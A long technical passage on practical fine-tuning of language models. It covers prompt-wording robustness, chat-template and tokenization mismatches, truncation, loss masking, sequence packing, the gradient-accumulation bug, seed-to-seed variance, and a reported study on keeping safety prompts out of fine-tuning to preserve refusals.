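In 2023, Sun and colleagues tried a related method that penalised the model when a reworded instruction changed its output probabilities, and trained only a short learned prefix instead of the model's own weights. Alpaca 7B's score on BIG-Bench with new instructions rose from 42.9 to 46.6. When they fine-tuned all the weights on the same paraphrases without the penalty, the score fell to 42.1, so adding paraphrases to the data isn't always enough.

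Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested several of these ideas under harder conditions. They trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others whose task types were absent from training. They compared using a single template per dataset with several ways of mixing templates, with CoIN, and with PPCL, which penalises differences in output probabilities. Most methods beat the single template, but the simplest were usually as good as the rest. One of the simplest used several templates over the whole run but only one in each batch. It raised the score with the worst template, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B.

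Putting all the templates for an example into the same batch worked less well. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared the updates that each template would make alone and found that they conflicted in direction for 57 to 64 per cent of the weights. The updates were still positively aligned overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, but averaging them cancels part of what the model would have learned from each.

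They also found a likely reason why CoIN added so little. Its loss compares representations at the end of the answer. A reworded copy has the same answer and the contrasting examples have different ones, so the model can lower the loss by recognising the answer. CoIN separated the examples very well there, but hardly at all at the end of the prompt, before the answer appears. When someone uses the model, the prompt is all it has. (The researchers didn't tune CoIN's own settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage.)

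No method came close to removing the problem in this test. The gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40 to 57 per cent of performance, and several of the mixing methods significantly lowered the worst-template score for Llama-3.1-8B. PAFT's much better figures come from a different setting, in which the model had been trained on the task it was tested on. Scoring by word overlap can also mark down correct answers in an unexpected form, although a second analysis, which ranked the possible answers by probability, gave mostly similar results.

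A developer who tunes a model for one job can therefore get much of the available stability from a varied set of prompts for that job. If the developer also writes the finished product's prompt, choosing one wording that works and keeping it may be enough. A general assistant must handle whatever its users type, so its tests should include instructions from people who have not seen the training data. Paraphrases from the model that wrote the training prompts are likely to be too similar to those prompts.

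## What has to match between the training format and the format in use?

A fine-tuned model works best when its input in use has the same layout, markers and token boundaries as its training text. Rewording an instruction often lowers a recent model's score by only a point or two, but a wrong layout can lower it far more, and the software rarely gives a warning. Safety prompts are a useful exception, since they can protect a model better if developers leave them out of training and add them afterwards.

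### Datasets with different layouts

Instruction datasets describe similar tasks in very different ways. In *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) sort these formats into three levels. Super-NaturalInstructions defines each task in full and may add worked examples. FLAN builds a short sentence around each record. CrossFit gives only keywords, such as "Summarize:".

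Unified Instruction Tuning rewrites every instruction into one chosen layout. The researchers wrote a few example pairs by hand, each showing the same task in the old layout and the new one, and GPT-3.5 converted the other instructions by following those examples. One pair turned "Translate to Spanish" into a two-sentence description of a translation task.

They tested this on a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they trained the model on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on unseen tasks from four collections with other formats. In the second, they trained on a mix of Super-NaturalInstructions and another collection, and tested in the Super-NaturalInstructions format. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference.

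| Treatment of the other layouts | Training and test layouts differ | Layouts mixed within training |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 4.6 | 38.2 |
| Converted by simple rules | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Converted by GPT-3.5 | 36.3 | 38.7 |

The jump from 4.6 is large, but the conversion changed more than the layout. The rules converted FLAN questions by leaving the task definition blank and filling the space for worked examples with solved questions from FLAN's training set. Those examples showed the model what form of answer to give, and exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer in another form. Using GPT-3.5 for the conversion instead of the rules helped most clearly for CrossFit, where the score rose from 43.7 to 49.1, probably because CrossFit's bare keywords leave the most to fill in.

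Mixed layouts within the training data did much less harm. Converting them raised the score by about half a point, and simple rules did as well as GPT-3.5. (The accompanying text says GPT-3.5 did slightly better, which doesn't match the averages.) Conversion helped more in a smaller experiment, raising the score from 28.3 to 30.7 when 20 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions were combined with 20 different tasks from another collection.

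GPT-3.5 sometimes changed the task when it rewrote an instruction, so the researchers had it write up to 32 versions and kept the one that led a second model, GPT-J, to assign the highest probability to the known answer to a worked example. Generating more versions kept helping at test time but added little in training. GPT-J could also do the converting after fine-tuning on about 3,000 pairs, and scored 36.0 in the first experiment. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing the target layout in advance, and that they tested research tasks, not the free-form requests of real users.

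### One conversation, rendered correctly and incorrectly

A chat model's template sets the layout, and each model family can have its own template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, compares two models fine-tuned from the same Mistral base. One puts each user message between a pair of markers, and the other puts a role marker before every message. The guide warns of drastically worse performance with the wrong markers but gives no figures.

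Here is how one exchange, the question "Name the capital of Australia" and the answer "Canberra.", can go right or wrong.

| Rendering | What the model reads | Likely symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in training | Start marker, user marker, question, end marker, assistant marker, "Canberra.", end marker | None |
| Correct, in use | Start marker, user marker, question, end marker, assistant marker | None |
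| Doubled start marker | Two start markers, then the rest as normal | Worse answers, with no error message |
| No assistant marker, in use | Start marker, user marker, question, end marker | The model may continue the user's message |
| No end marker, in training | The correct example without its last marker | The model answers and then keeps writing |
| Truncated, in training | Start marker, user marker, first part of a long question | The model learns nothing from the example |

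The doubled start marker appears when the chat template and the tokenizer each add one. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, a bug report by the user irvingjr, the code applies the chat template and then tokenizes the resulting text with the setting that adds special tokens turned on. According to the report, Hugging Face's own training code used the same setting. Turning the setting off fixes the problem, as does having the template function produce the tokens directly.

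Some mismatches are invisible in the text. *Tokenization Gotchas* compares Axolotl, a fine-tuning program, with Hugging Face's template code. Axolotl tokenizes each piece of the prompt separately and then joins the lists of token numbers, while the template code joins the text first and then tokenizes it. The same opening bracket in a user marker became token 518 in Axolotl and 29961 in the template code. The vocabulary has separate entries for a bracket with and without a space in front, and both print as a bracket. A model trained through Axolotl and served through the template would therefore receive a token at the start of every message that never appeared there in training. Axolotl tokenizes the pieces separately because the loss mask has to work on tokens, and this makes masking easier.

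A model can fail to learn the end marker even when every example contains it. Examples in a batch differ in length, so the code fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens and leaves those tokens out of the loss. Some tokenizers have no padding token, in which case the training library uses the end marker instead. If the code identifies padding by its token number, it also leaves the real end marker out of the loss, and the model isn't trained to stop. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers the company's fine-tuning library, warned of this and told developers to use different tokens for padding and the end marker. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* explains that the current version still has this fallback, so it is worth checking whether the loss mask excludes the real end marker.

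A model can also learn one end token while the serving software is set to stop at another. Some Qwen base models come with a chat template that closes each turn with one token, while the tokenizer lists a different one as the end of the text. Developers then have to set the end token by hand so that responses stop where they should.

Another problem can arise when a developer writes the first few characters of a reasoning model's answer to control its form, then lets the model continue. If the model has a separate reasoning section, the template closes that section before the answer begins, so the model may skip its reasoning.

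### Truncation

Training code cuts examples that exceed a maximum length. Hugging Face's library currently keeps the first 1,024 tokens by default, so the text it removes comes from the response. That limit is long enough for short chat answers but not for written-out reasoning. An example of average length in the Step 3.5 Flash data has about 8,300 tokens and would lose seven eighths of its text.

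If the prompt alone fills the length limit, truncation removes the whole response, and the model learns nothing from the example (provided the prompt is outside the loss). If the cut falls within the response, the model learns how such responses begin but not how they finish, and it sees no end marker. If many examples are cut this way, the model will probably write long, plausible openings and reach a conclusion too rarely. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* recommends looking at the distribution of lengths before choosing a limit. *SPECTRUM*, an October 2026 paper on self-distillation, reports the number of truncated examples, which was zero.

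### Which tokens count towards the loss

Most developers train on the response alone, but the software doesn't always do so by default. Hugging Face's library, by default, computes the loss only on the response if each record stores the prompt and response separately, but on every token, including the user's, if the record stores the conversation as a single list of messages. Two developers can therefore train on the same text with the same settings and get different loss masks.

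The choice changes how much the response matters. If the loss averages over all the tokens of an example, the response's share of it is

|y| / (|x| + |y|)

where |x| is the length of the prompt and |y| the length of the response. For a 900-token article with a 100-token summary, the summary gets 10 per cent of the weight, and the model spends most of that example learning to write articles. Prompts in the loss also mean that typing errors in an instruction become something the model learns to reproduce.

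*SPECTRUM* (2026) nevertheless trains on the prompts by design, and some experiments support this. Shi found that training on the instruction as well as the response helped most when instructions were long and responses short, or when the dataset was small, and attributed the gain to less overfitting. In 2024, Mathew Huerta-Enochian and Seung Yong Ko gave prompt tokens a fraction of the normal weight. On data with short responses, weights of 0.01 to 0.5 worked better on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while weights near 1 worked better for long answers.

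*LIONs* (2024) found the opposite for packed sequences. The table gives average scores on a standard set of benchmarks and on Arena-Hard's chat requests.

| Training set | Tokens in the loss | Benchmarks | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Prompts and responses | 47.95 | 5.1 |
| Smaller | Responses only | 48.34 | 5.2 |
| Larger | Prompts and responses | 47.14 | 3.9 |
| Larger | Responses only | 53.80 | 8.8 |

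The results may be compatible. The mask made almost no difference on the smaller set, and its advantage appeared only with more data. This would make sense if training on prompt tokens mainly protects against overfitting, which is more likely with few examples. A developer with a large dataset and responses of ordinary length has little reason to include the prompts in the loss. With a few thousand one-word answers, a small prompt weight is worth trying.

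### Packing several examples into one sequence

GPUs process a batch as a rectangle, so examples of 300, 500 and 200 tokens take up 1,500 positions if the code pads each one to 500. Packing puts them end to end in one row of 1,000. But a language model normally uses everything earlier in the row as context, so without a further restriction, the third example's answer depends partly on two unrelated conversations, which won't be there when someone uses the model.

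The row containing these three examples has 500,500 pairs of a token and a token it can attend to, including itself. Only 190,500 of those pairs lie within a single example, so 62 per cent cross a boundary between examples.

Preventing the leak takes two changes, which *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) worked out for BERT. An attention mask must restrict each token to its own example, and the position numbers must restart at each boundary. Without the restart, the third example would begin at position 800, whereas a user's first message begins at zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes both measures and a third, which drops the first token of each document from the loss because predicting it from the end of the previous document teaches the model nothing useful.

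The safeguards depend on the attention implementation. FlashAttention, a fast implementation, can infer the boundaries between examples from the position numbers, which restart at each new example. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* also describes an option to compute the boundaries in advance. With other implementations, information can leak between examples in an unpadded row, and an earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warned that packed neighbours might influence one another. IBM Research's *Improving Hugging Face training efficiency through packing with flash attention* reports faster training, lower peak memory use and no loss of convergence when the boundaries are kept.

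It is less clear how much a leak hurts. *GenCLS++* (2025) compared ordinary training, packing with leaks and packing with a mask on seven classification datasets. Ordinary training was best on five of them. On four datasets, masked packing beat leaky packing when the test prompt had no worked examples but did worse when it had some. The researchers suggest that access to earlier examples in the row trained the model to learn from worked examples. *Mixture-of-Instructions* (2024) likewise found that leaks lowered scores on complex reasoning but could raise them on code and maths.

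On the other hand, *Packing Analysis* (2024) compared packing with padding on models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, and reports that packing a dataset of single questions can substantially lower scores on tests with worked examples. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the previous example in a classification dataset shows the same task solved correctly, so reading it helps, whereas in a general dataset it's usually irrelevant. A model trained on a general dataset may therefore learn to ignore earlier examples.

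These comparisons don't isolate the effect of packing, because a packed run makes fewer updates than an unpacked one at the same nominal batch size. In *LIONs*, packing scored more than four points above padding on the smaller set with the same loss mask, but that gain may not come from the model attending to neighbouring examples.

Packing can also cut examples in two. The crudest method joins all the examples into one stream and cuts it at fixed intervals. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and examples of 700, 600, 400 and 300, the first cut falls 324 tokens into the second example, and the rest of its response starts the next row without its instruction. Best-fit packing takes examples from longest to shortest and puts each into the fullest row that still has room. It places 700 with 300 and 600 with 400, so it also needs two rows but cuts nothing. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*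 (2024) found that, on pretraining text, this method needed at most 0.003 per cent more rows than cutting a continuous stream.

No packing method can fit an example longer than the row. Hugging Face's default discards the excess, and another setting moves it to a separate row. The second setting keeps every token, but in an instruction dataset it produces pieces of responses with no question before them. The Beam developers split long documents at different points in each epoch, which makes sense for plain text. For instruction data, lengthening the row or removing the example is safer.

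### The gradient-accumulation error

A large batch may not fit in a GPU's memory. Gradient accumulation avoids this problem by splitting the batch into micro-batches, adding up their gradients and updating the weights once at the end. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives the example of four micro-batches of 8, which should have the same effect as one batch of 32.

Gradient accumulation, which splits a batch into micro-batches, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once, but in October 2024 it turned out that in most training software it did not. The usual code calculated the average loss per token within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages, which is correct only if every micro-batch has the same number of tokens in the loss. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 response tokens with a mean loss of 1.20, and another has 90 with a mean loss of 0.40. The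 usual code gives a loss of 0.80, but the average over all 100 tokens is 0.48.

| Method | Weight of each token in the short one | Weight of each token in the long one | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two means | 1/20 = 0.050 | 1/180 = 0.0056 | 0.80 |
| Average over all 100 tokens | 1/100 = 0.010 | 1/100 = 0.010 | 0.48 |

With the first method, a token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much as one in the long one. The fix is to add up the losses of all the tokens and divide once, by the total number of tokens in all the micro-batches:

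L = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_G) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_G)

where S is the summed loss of a micro-batch, n its number of tokens in the loss, and G the number of micro-batches. The code has to count the tokens before it processes the first micro-batch, which the old design didn't allow for.

According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), someone first noticed the problem in 2021, and the researcher Benjamin Marie later rediscovered it. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, split a batch of 16 in several ways and got a higher training loss with more micro-batches. When its engineers removed the division, all the curves coincided, so the denominator had caused the difference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) announced a correction the next day. Unsloth's proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every example has the same total loss, whatever its length. Without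 that assumption, the faulty loss can also be too low. If the short micro-batch above had a mean loss of 0.40 and the long one 1.20, the faulty value would still be 0.80, but the correct one would be 1.12.

The same error occurs when several GPUs each average the loss over their own tokens. The result then depends on the hardware, because changing the number of GPUs changes which examples are averaged together. Lambert and colleagues ran into this while building *Tulu 3* (2024) and chose to add up the token losses without dividing. The scale of the loss then depends on the number of tokens, so they tried several learning rates and settled on 0.000005.

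Giving short responses more weight isn't wrong in itself. With one example in each micro-batch, the faulty code gives every example equal weight, as *SPECTRUM* does on purpose and as NVIDIA chose to do for the second SFT stage of *Nemotron 3 Super*. The problem arises with larger micro-batches, where an example's weight unintentionally depends on which other examples share its micro-batch.

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that the error was still present in April 2026 in two popular training programs, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. They also found a worse one in DeepSpeed, a library many such programs use. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory to save GPU memory, it copied over only the first micro-batch's gradients. A run with eight micro-batches per step would have learned from an eighth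 of its data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 maths solutions, with three seeds for each version of the code.

| Version of the training code | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both errors | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| Separate program without either error | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The averaging error lowered the score by less than a point, which is within the variation between runs, though fixing it made the training loss less erratic. The harm may be greater with a dataset that mixes one-word labels and essays, because its micro-batches are much more uneven than those made up of long maths solutions.

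The DeepSpeed error lowered scores by five points and distorted other research. Several papers had reported that mixing SFT with reinforcement learning beat doing one after the other, but their baselines were SFT runs weakened by these errors or by poor settings. With the code corrected, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best mixed method. Earlier researchers had also given Llama-3.1-8B a simplified prompt template because it seemed unable to follow the full one. It followed the full template after correct SFT, so the earlier difficulty was probably due to undertraining rather than the template.

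### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that the size of this effect depends on the prompt template. Their rule, "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", is to fine-tune without a safety prompt and add one when people use the model. Their safety prompt was Meta's paragraph-long instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe.

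They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on the GSM8K maths problems for six epochs, with three seeds, then sent it 400 harmful requests. The last column gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 rated most harmful on a five-point scale.

| Template in training | Template in use | Maths score | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | With safety prompt | 6.52 | 0.00 |
| With safety prompt | With safety prompt | 33.51 | 18.08 |
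| Plain | Plain | 33.39 | 11.00 |
| Plain | With safety prompt | 30.00 | 1.08 |

Training with the safety prompt was the worst choice for safety, probably because fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour most on inputs that resemble the training examples. After training on thousands of maths problems under the safety prompt, the model has learned to answer whatever follows that prompt. If the prompt was left out of fine-tuning, it still triggers the refusals that Meta trained.

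The pattern held for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of harmful responses was 27.00 per cent when the safety prompt was present in both training and use, and 4.50 per cent when it was present only in use, while the maths score hardly differed. For Llama trained on OpenOrca data, the figures were 21.50 and 2.50 per cent, from single runs. Stopping training early did not balance maths and safety as well as leaving the safety prompt out of training.

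Adding 2,483 examples of refusals to the maths data also worked, but mainly on requests similar in style to those examples. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that begin as a maths problem and end by asking for something dangerous. With the safety prompt present in both training and use, the model complied with 38 per cent of these requests, or 12 per cent if it had also been trained on the refusals. With the safety prompt present only in use, it complied with 5 per cent without the refusal training and 4 per cent with it.

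The same experiment shows why developers shouldn't apply this exception generally. A model fine-tuned with Alpaca's template and tested with a minimal one solved 6.06 per cent of the maths problems, down from 15.31 per cent before fine-tuning. Adding a safety prompt to an otherwise unchanged template lowered the score by about three points. These models all date from 2023 and newer ones may respond differently, so developers should measure both the task score and refusals with the exact prompt they will deploy.

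### Checks before training

- Run a few conversations through the training code and the serving code, and compare the token numbers. Apart from a deliberate safety prompt, the part before the response should be identical.
- Print one example token by token with its loss mask. The response and its end marker should count, and padding should not.
- Count the examples that exceed the length limit, and those with no response left after the cut.
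- In a packed row, replace the first example with another of the same length. The loss on the second example should stay the same.
- Process the same 16 examples as one batch and as 16 micro-batches, and compare the loss and the updated weights. Apart from rounding, they should agree. Comparing the loss alone could miss an error like DeepSpeed's.
- Fine-tune on a handful of examples, load the result in the serving software and see whether it answers and stops.

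## Why do two runs of the same recipe produce different models?

Small random differences early in training can grow until two runs answer the same question differently. Changing the random seed changed the score by less than a point in several recent experiments on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but by several points in others. A change of several points is enough to hide the effect of a better dataset or be mistaken for it.

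### Where the variation comes from

The seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Full fine-tuning on instructions normally adds no new weights, so every run starts from the same model. With LoRA, the matrix A usually starts at random values and B at zero. Their product BA is then zero, and the runs still begin with identical behaviour, but they separate at the first update. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix and η is the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent gives

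BA = −η G AᵀA

A has only r rows, so the update keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along r random directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, that is 16 of 4,096 directions, and a different seed gives a different set.

Two runs with the same seed may still differ, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPUs split long sums among many processors, and the order of additions can change with the type or number of GPUs. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) measured how much a search model varied across four runs. Three shared a seed, but one of those three ran on different GPUs, so the measured spread reflects hardware as well as seeds.

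Changing the seed may also leave part of the recipe fixed. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) trained five students per condition and varied LoRA's starting values and the data order, but all five learned from the same teacher-generated data. Regenerating that data could add variation that doesn't appear in the five runs.

### Training variation and sampling error

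A score is also uncertain because a test contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

A score of 76 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.35 points. Training the model again doesn't reduce or measure this error, because every run is tested on the same questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that read images and text, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs of one finished model, but notes that these don't show whether two models really differ.

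A bigger test doesn't make training more repeatable. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and the test's sampling error is 1.35 points, the combined uncertainty of one score is √(4.4² + 1.35²), or 4.6 points. Ten times as many questions would lower it only to 4.4.

Which error is larger depends on the experiment. For a small text classifier tested on 1,065 items, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives a seed standard deviation of 1.59 points and a sampling error of 1.23 when training used a fifth of the data. With half the data, the figures were 0.73 and 1.10. With all of it, four seeds scored between 86.8 and 86.9 per cent. (The first two seed figures come from only two runs each.)

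### What the BERT experiments found

Researchers first studied this problem closely on BERT, a 2018 Google language model that they mostly used to classify text. Fine-tuning BERT usually adds a small output layer with random starting weights. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) combined 25 sets of starting weights for this layer with 25 data orders on each of three small tasks, and 15 of each on a larger task, for a total of 2,100 runs. The new layer held only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. The table gives standard deviations in points.

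| Task | Training examples | All runs | Same starting weights | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST (is a film review positive?) | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that starting weights and data order matter about equally. Judging by the table, most of the variation seems to come from the particular combination of the two, with neither having much effect alone. If they had acted separately and equally, fixing one would have cut the spread on RTE from 6.9 to about 4.9, but the spread barely changed.

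The best run on RTE scored 77.3, while earlier papers had reported 70.0 and 70.4 for the same model. On MRPC, the best run scored 91.4, above the published scores of three newer models. A researcher who trains an old model hundreds of times and a new one only a few times could easily rank them wrongly.

Part of the spread on the small tasks came from failed runs, which ended up no better than always giving the most common label. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, found that the training loss in these runs stayed near 0.693, or −ln(1/2), which is the loss from guessing between two labels. The model had not learned the new task at all, which counts against the popular explanation that it forgot what it knew as it learned the task. The results also count against the other explanation, a shortage of data, because nearly all the failures disappeared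 when the model was trained on only 1,000 examples for as many steps as with the full dataset.

"On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT" traces the failed runs to vanishing gradients. In a failed run on RTE, the gradients in the lower layers were almost a hundred times smaller than in a successful run, so only the top layers kept changing. The usual BERT training code had left out a correction that keeps the optimizer's first steps small. Restoring it and training for 20 epochs instead of 3 cut the standard deviation over 25 seeds from 3.9 to 0.8 on MRPC and from 25.6 to 1.8 on CoLA. On RTE it fell only from 4.5 to 2.7, but the average score rose from 50.9 to 67.3. Most of the original RTE runs had evidently failed, so their scores were close together even though they were poor.

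The remaining variation came from generalisation. Successful runs reached almost the same training loss but did noticeably better or worse on new examples.

This kind of failure should be rarer now, because current instruction tuning adds no classification layer and standard optimizers include the correction. A learning rate that is too high can still ruin a run. Collapse also still occurs, as in one of the Llama-2 runs on mislabelled reviews in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*. The differences in generalisation are likely to persist in newer models too, because many sets of weights can fit the same training examples.

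### The same score with different answers

Two runs can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many questions. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained a model on 13 tasks with five seeds each. Their title refers to large language models, but they tested only RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT from 2019. (An earlier preprint lists the authors as Zhou, Savova and Wang.)

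On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy averaged 85.05 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Yet any two runs gave different answers to about 5.2 per cent of the questions. The approximate breakdown for 1,000 questions is as follows:

| | Run B right | Run B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run A right | 824 | 26 |
| Run A wrong | 26 | 124 |

Both runs get 850 right, although 52 answers differ, because the changes cancel. Mosbach and colleagues distinguish two measures of variation by the order of calculation. The usual measure averages over the questions in each run, then takes the variance across runs. Per-point stability takes the variance across runs for each question, then averages those variances. On BoolQ, the per-question variance is about 0.026. If each answer changed independently, accuracy over BoolQ's 3,270 test questions would have a standard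 deviation of √(0.026/3,270), or 0.28 percentage points, close to the 0.24 that Bui and colleagues measured.

Answers don't always change independently between runs. On the paper's SuperGLUE version of RTE, scores averaged 69.6 with a standard deviation of 18.22. Three runs near 84 and two near 47 would give about those figures, which suggests that two runs failed. Some of the paper's agreement figures for other tasks are impossible given the accuracies, but those for BoolQ are consistent with them.

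Changes in individual answers matter more to someone using the model than average accuracy does. A clinic that retrains a model each month might see the same accuracy every time while the advice for particular patients changes.

### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to write their reasoning in Greek. When accuracy did not improve, they spent weeks treating this as a data problem and built five more datasets. Then they repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed.

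The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters for each token. The researchers trained it with LoRA on Greek examples with written-out reasoning and tested it on 1,000 Greek questions in maths, common sense and logic.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10 |
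| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3 |

The standard deviation is 4.4 points and the range is 7.7, larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured by comparing single runs. They withdrew or corrected five conclusions.

Most of the drop came from the logic questions, which ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The logic score averages the accuracy on these three classes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that changing the seed lowered one model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent, because the model had started answering "unknown" instead. Accuracy on the other two classes hardly changed. A fall of 67.4 points in one class lowers the logic score by 22.5 points and the overall average by 7.5, almost the whole range in the table. Unlike the scattered changes on BoolQ, these changes all went in the same direction. The test gave true statements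 a ninth of the total weight, so a different test could have produced a much smaller standard deviation.

The reasoning stayed in Greek across seeds, with a measured Greek share that rounded to 1.00 each time, though a measure at its maximum has little room to vary. Median reasoning length was 132, 148 and 152 words, a standard deviation of about 7 per cent of the average. Accuracy varied slightly less, by about 6 per cent of its average. Length is still the more useful measure here because training cut the median from 1,010 words in the original model to about 150, a change large enough to be obvious from one run.

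### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose two recipes each get n runs, and the scores of each vary with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference Δ at the usual 5 per cent level, with a 90 per cent chance of success, Δ has to be at least 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors. Rearranging gives the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use:

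n ≥ 2 ( (1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ )²

With σ = 4.4, a difference of 6.3 points gives 2 × (14.256/6.3)² = 10.2, so each recipe needs 11 runs. A difference of 3.2 points gives 39.7, so each needs 40. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. The researchers didn't have the budget for either experiment.

These numbers depend on σ, which three runs estimate poorly. The 95 per cent interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the lower end, three runs per recipe would be enough to detect a difference of 6.3 points, while at the upper end it would take 406 runs per recipe. The interval also assumes that scores are normally distributed, but two good runs and one bad one look more like an occasional failure. If so, one failure in three runs is consistent with a true failure rate from about 1 to 91 per cent.

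The first few additional runs narrow the interval for σ quickly. With five runs, the interval spans 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with ten, 0.7 to 1.8 times.

One accuracy effect held up across repeated training. Among 15 separately trained versions of the Qwen model, the six trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while the nine that went through a second phase with ordinary conversations added averaged 66.7. Only about 4 of the 5,005 ways to split the 15 scores into groups of six and nine give a difference this extreme, so it would rarely arise by chance if the type of training made no difference (p = 0.0008). Removing logic questions that overlapped with the training data reduced the gap to 5.3 points (p = 0.0164).

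However, the 15 runs came from the project's history rather than a planned experiment, and they used several versions of the dataset. When the researchers compared only runs from the same version, just 16 arrangements were possible and the real one ranked second, for a p-value of 0.125. Three of the six reasoning-only runs repeated a single recipe with different seeds. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the order reversed (62.5 against 68.1), on one run each. The effect is probably real for this Qwen model, but a balanced repeat would be much stronger evidence.

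### Are other recent models as unstable?

The Greek study covers only mixtures of experts trained with LoRA. It suggests that a new seed might send tokens to different experts and so train different parts of the model, but it included no dense model for comparison. Several other papers allow a rough comparison. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained three dense models to use tools, with five seeds each. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated a LoRA run on trivia questions three times, and *Routing by Analogy* (2026) fine-tuned OLMoE, a smaller mixture of experts.

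| Described in | Model | Test | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* | Ordinary LoRA baseline | TriviaQA | 0.1 |
| *Tulu 3* | Llama 3.1 8B | Benchmark average | 0.1 |
| *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Three models, 3B to 8B | Tool use | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| *Tulu 3* | Llama 3.1 70B | Benchmark average | 1.3 |
| *Routing by Analogy* | OLMoE | Three knowledge tests | 0.5 to 1.9 |
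| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Greek questions | 4.4 |

The Greek result is at the high end. OLMoE varied much less, so a mixture of experts isn't enough by itself to produce a spread of 4.4 points. Size doesn't guarantee stability either, since the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model scored 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6 with three seeds, while the 8-billion-parameter one scored between 59.8 and 60.1 with five. The tests differ too much to conclude more, because an average over many benchmarks smooths out changes that would be visible on a single small test.

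Scores on the same test can also vary more between runs of one recipe than between runs of another. In the trivia experiment, the ordinary LoRA runs scored 52.2, 52.2 and 52.0 per cent, while runs of a more complicated method scored 69.9, 66.5, 67.0 and 66.5. Repeating only the baseline would have missed the new method's larger variation.

### Seeds and measured biases

Behaviour other than accuracy can also depend on the seed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what percentage to allocate to a purpose, both with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. The difference between its answers gives a bias score from −1 to 1.

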